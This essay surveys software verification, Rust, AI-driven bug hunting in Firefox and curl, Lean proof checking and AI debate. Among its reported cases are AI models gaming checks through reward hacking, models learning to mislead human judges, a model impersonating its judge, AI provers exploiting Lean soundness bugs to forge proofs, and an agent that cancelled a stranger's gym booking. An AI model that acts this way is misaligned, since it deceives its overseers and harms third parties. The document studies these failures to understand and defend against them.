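Proof creates some new places for mistakes, since someone has to write the specification and the proof. Fonseca and colleagues point out that these mistakes usually do no harm by themselves. A verified component fails only if there is a mistake in the code and another in the specification or verifier that hides it. In libcrux only the specification was wrong, so the code still gave the right answers. But the two mistakes are not always independent, because the same people often write both the code and the specification and can misread a standard the same way twice. When HACL*'s developers corrected two faulty specifications, they had to change the code as well, which suggests that the code contained the same errors.

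Proof could also shift flaws into unproved code by drawing programmers' attention away from it. Kobeissi's company suspects that Cryspen's programmers concentrated on the parts they could verify and neglected ordinary review. The flaw counts do not show whether this happened, because nobody has compared Cryspen's unproved code with similar code from a team that uses no proofs. The worry is plausible, though, because most of the nine flaws in unproved code were mistakes that a careful reader would have noticed.

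As with seL4, proof leaves much less to search for flaws. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that skipped the verified code and tested its interfaces with everything else. The tool detected 13 of the 16 bugs they found. HACL*'s reviewers can likewise spend most of their time on 1,800 lines and the specifications. An attacker can read the same lines, but the defender has a realistic chance of checking them all first.

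### When an AI system writes the proof

Nearly all of these flaws were accidents, and some of the confidence in verified software depends on that. Researchers have found about one critical bug a year in Coq. Monniaux and Boulmé are not very worried, because someone would have to stumble on such a bug, notice nothing odd, and end up with a believable proof of something false. They assume that CompCert's developers would not exploit one on purpose. An AI system that searches for any proof the checker will accept might exploit one without intending to deceive anyone.

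*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI prover. Eight automatic checks reject its work if it has weakened the specification, invented an axiom, edited a file it should not touch, or made the verifier accept something without a proof. They also detect whether it has recovered an old proof from the project's history. The developers used such checks instead of prompt instructions wherever they could. CryptoProver verified an existing implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher against its published standard without changing the code, and the developers report that verifying a production library takes hours.

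That time does not include writing the specification and the trusted library, which must be done before the prover starts. The checks can stop an AI system from weakening a specification, but they would not have caught the wrong rounding constant in libcrux, which was in the file from its first version.

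## Memory-safe languages and the hunt for bugs in Firefox

Most programs are too large and change too often for anyone to prove them correct. Their developers have two easier ways to protect them from attackers. They can write in a programming language that rules out a class of flaw, as Google increasingly does for its Android phone software. They can also try to find and fix flaws until few remain, as Mozilla began doing with AI models in 2026 for its Firefox browser.

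### Letting the compiler refuse dangerous code

In C and C++, programmers decide how much memory to reserve for each piece of data and when to release it, and the languages do little to catch their mistakes. If a program reserves room for ten numbers and writes an eleventh, it overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which is called a buffer overflow. If it releases a block of memory but keeps using the old address, it may read or change unrelated data that now occupies the block, which is called use-after-free. An attacker who can choose the data involved in either error can sometimes take over the program.

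Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists a use-after-free error that had been in the browser for 20 years. Firefox stored the address of an entry in a table. A later step moved the table to a new block of memory and freed the old one, but the code kept using the old address.

The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects code like this. In Rust each piece of data has one owner, and the program releases the memory when the owner goes away. Other code can borrow the data, but only for as long as the data exists. Any number of borrowers can read the data at once, but code can't change it while other code is borrowing it. In the Firefox example, holding the entry's address counts as borrowing from the table, and moving the table counts as a change, so the compiler would report an error before the program ran. The compiler often can't predict a buffer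 overflow, so Rust programs check positions in a list as they run, and stop if one is out of range.

This amounts to a small machine-checked proof for every program, and it takes little work because the specification is always the same. Rust's designers had to define correct memory use only once, while seL4's developers had to describe everything their kernel does. The compiler rejects some harmless programs because it cannot prove they are harmless, and programmers have to rewrite them.

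Some code cannot follow the rules. A driver has to write to particular hardware addresses, and many Rust programs need to call older C code. Programmers put such code in blocks marked "unsafe", where they can use raw memory addresses without the compiler checking that they do so correctly. These blocks are part of the trusted base and can contain the old kinds of flaw. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic's model found one in the unsafe code of a program that runs virtual machines. The flaw let someone using a virtual machine write into the host computer's memory, although the model could not turn this into a working attack.

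Rust also cannot check whether a program does what its users want. In August 2026 Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier's blog, described how an Australian named Andrew asked an AI agent to book gym classes. The agent found that the booking system let anyone cancel anyone else's place, and tested this by removing the person at the top of a waiting list Andrew was on. A booking system written in Rust could have the same flaw and still be memory-safe.

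### Google's results with Android

Memory flaws fell from more than 70 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20 percent by 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). A share can fall just because other flaws become more common, so the number of flaws per line of code is more informative. Google had found one potential memory flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million.

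The gap is so large that two weaknesses in the comparison hardly matter. The Rust rate is based on a single flaw, and people have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code because it is newer. But even if Google had found only one in every hundred memory flaws in its Rust code, and every one in its C and C++, the density in Rust would still be 50 times lower.

The figures also suggest that unsafe blocks are less dangerous than their name implies. They contain about 4 percent of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines. If those lines were as prone to memory flaws as C, they would contain about 200. Vander Stoep suggests that they have fewer because unsafe blocks keep most of Rust's checks, programmers isolate them from other code, and reviewers look at them more carefully. Google caught the one known flaw, a buffer overflow in an image decoder, before release. An attacker could not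 have exploited it on most devices, because Android's memory manager surrounds large blocks of memory with off-limits areas and the overflow would have crashed the program.

This protection seems to require little extra work from Google's engineers. They spend about 25 percent less time reviewing changes in Rust than changes in C++, and they withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Engineers may choose Rust for easier projects, so the language may not explain all of the difference. Google has used Rust mainly for new code, and it still has plenty of C and C++.

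In the comments on LWN's *Firefox* (2026), one reader suggested that Rust might be less necessary if AI models can find nearly every flaw in a C program. Another replied that AI makes Rust more valuable, because attackers will need much less time to find and exploit any flaw that developers release. The second argument is stronger as long as developers keep adding code, because Rust's compiler checks each change before anyone can attack it.

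### When more searching starts to help the defender

Fixing flaws one at a time can also give defenders an advantage, if they can find nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 paper *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* contains a simple model of this. Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random, and attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed. The expected number of usable flaws is then

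A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither side's effort exceeds what it would take to find all N. The table shows what happens in a program with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Share that defenders miss | Expected number only attackers know |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 20 | 80% | 16 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 80 | 20% | 16 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 99 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

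More searching by both sides helps attackers until each side has found half the flaws, and helps defenders after that. Anderson's program with a million bugs would be near the top of such a table, because its defenders had found only 1 percent of them. The last few rows matter most to an attacker who needs a single flaw. Even when each side has found 90 of the 100 flaws, attackers can expect to have nine that nobody has fixed. Once defenders have found all 100, attackers gain nothing by spending more.

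The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that each hour of searching is equally productive until the flaws run out, and that no new flaws appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that relaxing the first two assumptions does not change the basic pattern. Defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might if they use similar AI tools. New flaws are a bigger problem. If developers add 20 a month and reviewers find half of all existing flaws each month, the number left after each review will settle at about 20.

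In the model, a flaw also becomes harmless once defenders find it. In practice, someone must first write a working fix, and users must install it.

AI developers search in a similar way for prompts that make a chatbot misbehave, but they are less likely to find them all. There may be far too many such prompts, and retraining a model to resist some of them can make it vulnerable to others.

### What AI models found in Firefox

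Until recently, AI models were more of a burden than a help to Mozilla's security team. Anyone could easily get a model to write a plausible but false bug report, which an engineer then spent hours disproving. Mozilla solved this with a system that assigns a model one part of the code, tells it there is a bug there, and asks it to build a test that triggers the bug. Another tool detects memory errors when the test runs, so a false report usually fails before it reaches an engineer. Carlini and colleagues had a similar experience with an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6. They sent Mozilla 112 bugs it had found, and all of them were real.

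Firefox 148 included fixes for 22 security bugs that Opus 4.6 had found. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of these high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Few of these bugs would be enough on their own to take over someone's computer. Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox with few privileges, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Earlier work also blocked some of the models' attacks. In recent years, researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. Mozilla changed Firefox to lock these templates by default instead of fixing each case. Its logs show that the models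 tried this route many times without success. As with Rust, one design change had removed a whole group of flaws, including any that nobody had found yet.

Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The numbers do not yet show that Mozilla is running out of bugs to find. Mythos Preview found about 12 times as many as Opus 4.6, although Mozilla had also improved its tools and searched more widely. In May, Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not yet found all the bugs. In July, Mozilla (2026) fixed more use-after-free errors in Firefox 153, and its August advisory for Firefox 154 lists two that Amy Burnett of OpenAI reported. Some of these errors may have been in new code.

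### Signs that flaws are getting harder to find

Curl, a program for transferring data that has more than 20 billion installations, is a better place to look for a shrinking supply of bugs. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes its first Mythos scan in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, probably including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities. In May 2026 Mythos examined about 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described behavior that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

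Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. He noted that bugs in curl were getting harder to find as his team fixed them, as one would expect if the supply is finite. A single scan cannot show which explanation matters more. The scan was also fairly light compared with the work of Carlini and colleagues, who ran Mythos about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Stenberg did not think all of curl's bugs had been found, and researchers sent more reports while he was drafting his post.

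The OpenBSD search found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. In *Cybersecurity after Mythos*, mtslive takes this as evidence that software doesn't contain an endless supply of vulnerabilities, because otherwise the search should have found something like a thousand such flaws instead of one. Some people drew the opposite conclusion. The count of one leaves out several dozen other findings that Mythos produced in the same search for under $20,000, but a team of programmers could still fix that many.

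### More findings than people can check

Finding flaws is no longer the slowest step for many projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by* a human gives figures for 281 open-source projects that Anthropic had scanned by May 22, 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities that Mythos reported | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
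| Judged to be real | 1,726 |
| Reported to the projects | 1,596 |
| Fixed | 97 |

The outside firms confirmed 91 percent of the reports they reviewed, but Anthropic probably did not choose those reports at random, so the rest may be less accurate. The model also judged severity poorly. It rated eight of 27 published vulnerabilities critical, but later reviewers agreed about only one. In another case, the attacker would first have needed a privileged internal password, which the model could not easily have learned from the code.

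For these projects, D in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula should be the number of flaws fixed rather than found. By that measure, the defenders were still near the top of the table. An attacker with a similar model could find many of the same flaws and would need to exploit only a few of them.

### Who expects the defenders to win

Mozilla announced that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla argues that attackers used to benefit from flaws that only expert humans could find, because they could spend months looking for a single one. If a machine can find all such flaws cheaply, attackers gain much less from that long search.

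Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to gain more in the long run, but warn that attackers may have the advantage during the transition. They compare AI models with fuzzers, which helped attackers at first but became a standard tool for securing software. Anthropic sells AI models, so it has an interest in this forecast, but Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted the same sequence seven years earlier.

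Schneier broadly agrees, but with more conditions. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), he writes that finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it, and that many systems never receive fixes. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), he and a co-author ask which side AI will favor and answer, "The defense eventually, probably". They are most confident about phones, browsers and major internet services, whose makers can test and deliver fixes quickly.

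In September 2026, Microsoft was about to fix roughly 972 vulnerabilities in one monthly update, up from 570 in July and 620 in August. Schneier predicted at the time that such numbers would keep rising as AI models improve, then fall as the models run out of flaws to find. Others can check this prediction, though he did not say when the fall would come.

### Organizations that patch late

Attackers can also learn from every fix where the flaw was, by comparing the old and new versions of a program, and then attack anyone who has not updated. Schneier notes that AI models are good at this too, so he thinks users now have to install fixes immediately. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic started from a known flaw in Linux and, in less than a day and for under $2,000, built an attack that takes full control of a machine.

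A better search by defenders can therefore leave an organization that does not install fixes worse off. Suppose that each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws in the earlier example, and that the software's developers publish fixes for the flaws defenders find. Attackers can then expect to have nine flaws to use against organizations that update at once, but about 99 against those that never update, where they can use any flaw that either side has found.

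Many organizations are slow to install security updates. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing them within two weeks. They argue that slow businesses have been relatively safe because vulnerable companies outnumber skilled attackers, and most were not worth an attacker's time. AI makes each attack cheaper, so more of these companies become worth attacking. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result does not help them, because it assumes that defenders spend more as attackers do. Murphy and Stone expect many to invest in security only after a very costly attack.

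A company that runs an AI model on its own servers is in a better position, because it can replace the model for all its users at once. If it has published the model for others to download, it cannot make them update their copies.

Many household appliances and industrial machines are difficult or impossible to update. Schneier and his co-author recommend putting such devices behind an up-to-date firewall and giving each part of a system only the access it needs. AI models may also be worse at finding flaws in industrial and medical software, because their training data includes less of it. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* warns that an attacker who knows one of these fields well could make up for the models' weakness. The manufacturer has experts too, but it may have no way to deliver a fix.

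## Proof checkers: verifying mathematics that an AI has written

Mozilla's engineers stopped wasting time on false bug reports once each report had to come with a test that triggered the bug. Mathematicians can similarly refuse to trust an AI-written proof until a program has checked every step. The most popular program for this is Lean, the language in which AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip.

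Checking proofs by hand is slow. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that a prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 wrong proofs in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and reviewers took two months to ask the question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed another year to repair it.

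### A large search and a small kernel

A Lean proof starts with a precise statement. This one says that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines are the statement that if a is twice m and b is twice n, then a + b is 2 × (m + n). The last line is the proof. It replaces a with 2 × m and b with 2 × n, then multiplies out 2 × (m + n), so both sides become 2 × m + 2 × n.

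The command "rw" runs a small program that works out the detailed steps. Lean records them in a proof term, a long expression in which each step applies a rule or a known theorem to earlier results. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks every step. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, adds that users can export proofs and check them with other programs. (Leonardo de Moura created Lean.)

The trusted base doesn't include whatever found the proof, because a mistake there produces a term that the kernel rejects. If someone changed the statement to a + b = 2 × (m + n) + 1, a sound kernel would reject the proof whatever its last line was. The prover's skill and motives therefore don't matter. A model that wanted to deceive its users could write a persuasive argument in English, but the wording would have no effect on the kernel.

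Some discoveries are easy to check without a long proof. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. He credited Claude Fable with work that led to it. The counterexample is an explicit map in three dimensions, so checking it mostly takes algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and others posted Lean checks on the day of the announcement.

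### Proofs too long for anyone to read

AI companies produced such proofs in bulk during 2026. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean proof, for about $2,000 of computing in total, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. In October it released 722 manuscripts. Around 45 percent came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, the blog of Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard.

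OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean code prevents errors, because three manuscripts picked at random would all lack it about one time in six.

Anthropic produced the longest proof in August, when its Claude agents took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting a known proof in a form Lean can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, including 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate. Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, is less than a fifth as long. People set priorities and offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

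When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof, his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to vouch for the proof until it had compiled on a machine that Anthropic gave him access to, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking the proof took a lot of computing, but he did not have to follow 13 million lines of argument.

*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the proof with the papers it follows. Some intermediate theorems cover only the special cases that the proof needs, and others use different definitions. None of the differences Asher investigated was a mathematical error. They do not weaken the final theorem either, because the kernel checks every step from the axioms to the last line. They would matter to a mathematician who reused an intermediate result and assumed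 it was as general as the version in the paper.

### Three bugs in Lean

All of this assumes that the checker is sound. If Lean accepts a proof of one contradiction, anyone can use that contradiction to prove any statement. For example, if 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by any number shows that the number equals zero, so all numbers are equal.

Lean files can also contain programs that run while Lean reads them, so a hostile file can interfere with Lean. For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. It runs the file in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as plain data, and checks the data against a trusted copy of the statement.

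On July 22, 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel did not reject certain definitions that contained leftover variables, so a hostile program could get any theorem accepted. Lean's release notes (2026) point out that the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in more direct ways. The bug did not affect Comparator.

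The next bug did get past comparator. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof and listed no axioms that would have revealed the problem. Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it too.

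Lean's kernel had skipped a check on one complicated way of defining data types, so the file could pass off a value of one type as a value of another. Nanoda did not have this bug, but according to Lean's notice about the fix (2026), Kumar's file also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda that its developers had only recently fixed.

Three days after the file appeared, Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* by de Moura (2026) reports that Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and adopted it after a colleague reviewed it. They promised more testing and more independent checkers, and told anyone who handles untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) advises organizations that rely on Lean for security to recheck their old proofs with the repaired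 kernel. He also quotes de Moura's prediction that such cases will continue because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic post about the Collatz case, notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, which checks seL4's proofs.

The third bug was outside the kernel. The security company Trail of Bits came across it while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and described it in September in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Lean can evaluate an expression from its logical definition or, more quickly, by running compiled code. For one text-handling function, the two methods could give different results, and the researchers used this mismatch to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

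A careful reader could have caught this forgery, because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms, while the fake proof depended on a fourth, which amounts to trusting the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the underlying memory error within about three hours of the report and the disagreement within five days.

### When the search finds the bug first

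Suppose an AI model searches for any proof the kernel will accept, and one attempt in a billion happens to exploit a bug. The table shows how many of the accepted proofs would then be wrong.

| Statement | Chance that an attempt finds a real proof | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| Hard | 1 in a million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Very hard | 1 in 10 billion | About 10 in 11 |
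| False | None | All |

The bug is equally rare in every row, but it matters most for the hardest problems, which are also the ones people most want AI to solve. Training can make it more common, because if developers reward a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, a model that happens to exploit a bug learns to do it again.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet on whether such a forgery will fool experts. Max, who has worked on formal methods for about eight years, is betting that within a year someone will publish an AI-written Lean proof that passes comparator, gets attention from at least two experienced Lean programmers, and has a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to find. He argues that this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat.

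Thomas, who writes programs that extend Lean, also expects models to cheat but thinks experts will probably catch them sooner. He argues that forgeries tend to be brittle and that Lean gives experts many ways to inspect them. For example, if someone writes out the faulty definition in Kumar's file as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before it reaches the kernel. He worries more about a forgery hidden in an enormous proof.

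The Collatz case supports Thomas's view, but it was an easy test. Hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be resolved that way, and reviewers, including Claude, could tell that the proof was forged. A forged proof of something that mathematicians already believe would attract less suspicion.

Running several checkers helps, since a false proof has to get past all of them. If two checkers each had an unrelated one-in-a-billion bug, a false proof would get past both by accident only once in a billion billion attempts. Kumar's file shows why that figure doesn't apply to a deliberate attacker, who can find the bugs separately and combine them.

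A stronger defense is to prove the checker itself correct. Kumar co-wrote Candle, a checker verified in this way, and his company uses it, so he had a commercial reason to make Lean look bad. Volunteers are working on a verified kernel for Lean called lean4lean. After a kernel is fixed, anyone can also rerun it on every old proof to find out which ones depended on the bug, which gives the defender an advantage that most software companies lack.

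### Whether the theorem says what people think it says

A perfect kernel would still check only the statement it was given. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, ℕ includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Someone would notice this mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If a programmer accidentally required a to be both greater than 5 and less than 3, the theorem would have a one-line proof, because no number meets both conditions.

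Course notes from MIT call this specification risk and leave it to people to manage. The risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem, because stating it takes only whole numbers, addition and powers. Comparator also confirmed that Anthropic's statement of the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, whose definitions human experts have checked.

Other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Buzzard estimates that the definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines, most of them written by AI, and he has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the list, because the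 theorem would be false if one were. It is weaker evidence that the list has no extra, wrongly defined entry, because "every finite simple group is on this list" stays true if the list is too long.

Lean code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counted around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture.

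Anthropic handled this more openly when it published a Lean formalization of its four lattice papers, which include the quantum attack. It also listed where the formal version differs from the papers. The computer scientist Richard DeMillo links to the list in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) and warns that formal correctness does not establish equivalence to every published claim. Results about running time need particular care. For instance, a formalization has to define what counts as one step of a computation, and if the definition allows too much in one step, the theorem could be true without describing any computer that someone might build.

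DeMillo has argued since the 1970s that mathematics is reliable because people discuss and test each other's proofs. The 13 million lines about Fermat suggest that he is wrong about the steps of a proof, since no group of people could discuss that many. But his argument still applies to definitions and statements, where Lean offers little help. A working attack avoids this problem. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) observes that anyone could confirm the break of a weakened HAWK by running the code and watching it recover keys, whereas a Lean proof of a subtler speedup depends heavily on the theorem's wording.

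People have a growing amount left to check. Google DeepMind has used AI to formalize thousands of papers, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026). The collection's website, Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, warns that people still need to check that the Lean statements match the originals.

### Which tasks AI can practice

Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes how much the effort of checking varies between tasks. A sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Someone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in seconds, but testing it takes years.

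Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help, which the table applies to a Lean proof, a guess at a 128-bit encryption key and a new diet.

| Property | Lean proof | Encryption key | Diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what counts as a good answer | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Checking an answer takes seconds | Usually | Yes | No |
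| Many answers can be checked at once | Yes | Yes | Only at great expense |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes, if the statement is right and the checker sound | Yes | No |
| Better answers get higher scores | No | No | Partly |

The first four properties explain why AI improves quickly at such tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Fast, accurate scoring gives the model more useful corrections per day. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes this as how far an AI can "practice" a task.

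An encryption key is easy to check but hard to find, because a guess with 127 of its 128 bits right produces the same gibberish as any other wrong guess, so practice gives no hint where to look next. Lean also rejects a nearly correct proof outright, but a prover can break a theorem into smaller ones and solve them separately, as Claude did 29,511 times. Wei also notes that trainers can get a more gradual score by averaging a model's results over many problems.

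As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of them are easy to verify. He also acknowledges that it would be hard for a benchmark without the first four properties to become popular. The benchmarks therefore show that AI does well on verifiable tasks, but they include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

People can sometimes make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or thorough tests. A formal specification does the same for software. But someone still has to decide whether the specification captures what people want, and that decision has few of Wei's five properties. If he is right, AI will improve faster at proving theorems about a system than at judging whether they are the right theorems to prove.

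## Debate between AI systems, where no program can check the answer

Lean can check a proof because someone has stated the theorem precisely. Nobody can specify a good research plan or a fair contract that precisely, so a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, has to decide whether the answer is right. Scalable oversight is the task of supervising AI systems that are more capable than the judge. One of the main proposals for doing this is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks a winner.

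### Whether judging is easier than producing

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed Yudkowsky's view that people could not verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research. Christiano wrote that experience in research and development suggests that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* uses the same principle to argue for having AI systems do alignment research and people evaluate the results. Everyday experience also supports the principle, since reviewing a paper takes less time than writing one, and people can tell that an app is useful without being able to program it.

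Computer science also offers a clear counterexample. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. The author can choose an easy program, while the checker must handle any program. Checking seems easier than solving for problems in NP only because NP is limited to problems whose solutions are easy to check. In practice, a careful programmer can write a simple, secure program more easily than a reviewer can establish that a stranger's complicated program is secure.

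A reviewer can refuse complicated programs and ask for simpler ones. That works well with an honest supplier, but a dishonest one could hide a trap in a program that looks simple. The reviewer would then need someone else to point out the trap, but could usually confirm it easily, just as Mozilla's engineers could rerun the crash tests.

The disagreement is therefore about how often a judge would fail to recognize a flaw even after someone pointed it out. Optimists can cite security holes, which an attacker can demonstrate by using them, while pessimists can cite jury trials, where juries get some verdicts wrong even though lawyers explain each other's mistakes at length.

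### Training a model to win approval

A judge's mistakes matter more when developers train a model on the judge's verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, trained to predict people's ratings, scores each answer. If people tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, training can teach the first model to produce it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes to choose between two possible answers, with the passage available. The students had ten minutes and could run the program.

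| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate before training | Judges' error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, with general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, with two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. Among questions the model got wrong both times, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. The trained models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

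The programming reward probably encouraged this, since it checked only the two easiest tests. The researchers chose that reward because their students typically wrote only two or three simple tests. More time would probably have helped the judges, but developers who need many thousands of ratings can't pay for unlimited time either.

A similar problem appeared with larger models and an AI judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. They rewarded it whenever a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its final answer correct. They had the true answers but did not use them in this training. The judge's approval kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of the solutions contained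 text in which the model impersonated the judge or a critic.

### How a weak judge can catch a strong liar

Theorists have studied a version of this problem since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak judge that a claim is true, and the judge asks questions chosen partly at random. The sum-check protocol, one of the main tools, lets the judge check a total that would take the judge far too long to add up.

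Take the formula g(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y + 1. Setting x and y to 0 or 1 in all four ways gives 1, 2, 3 and 7, which add up to 13. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 15. One round goes like this:

1. The judge asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as an expression in x. The true answer is 7x + 3. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 3 and 10, which add up to 13 and would expose the lie. The prover therefore has to send a false expression whose two values add up to 15, such as 9x + 3, which gives 3 and 12.
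2. The judge confirms that 3 + 12 = 15, then picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 5. The false expression gives 48 there, while the true one gives 38.
3. The prover now has to defend a smaller false claim, that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 48. The judge can work out both values, 11 and 27, and see that they add up to 38.

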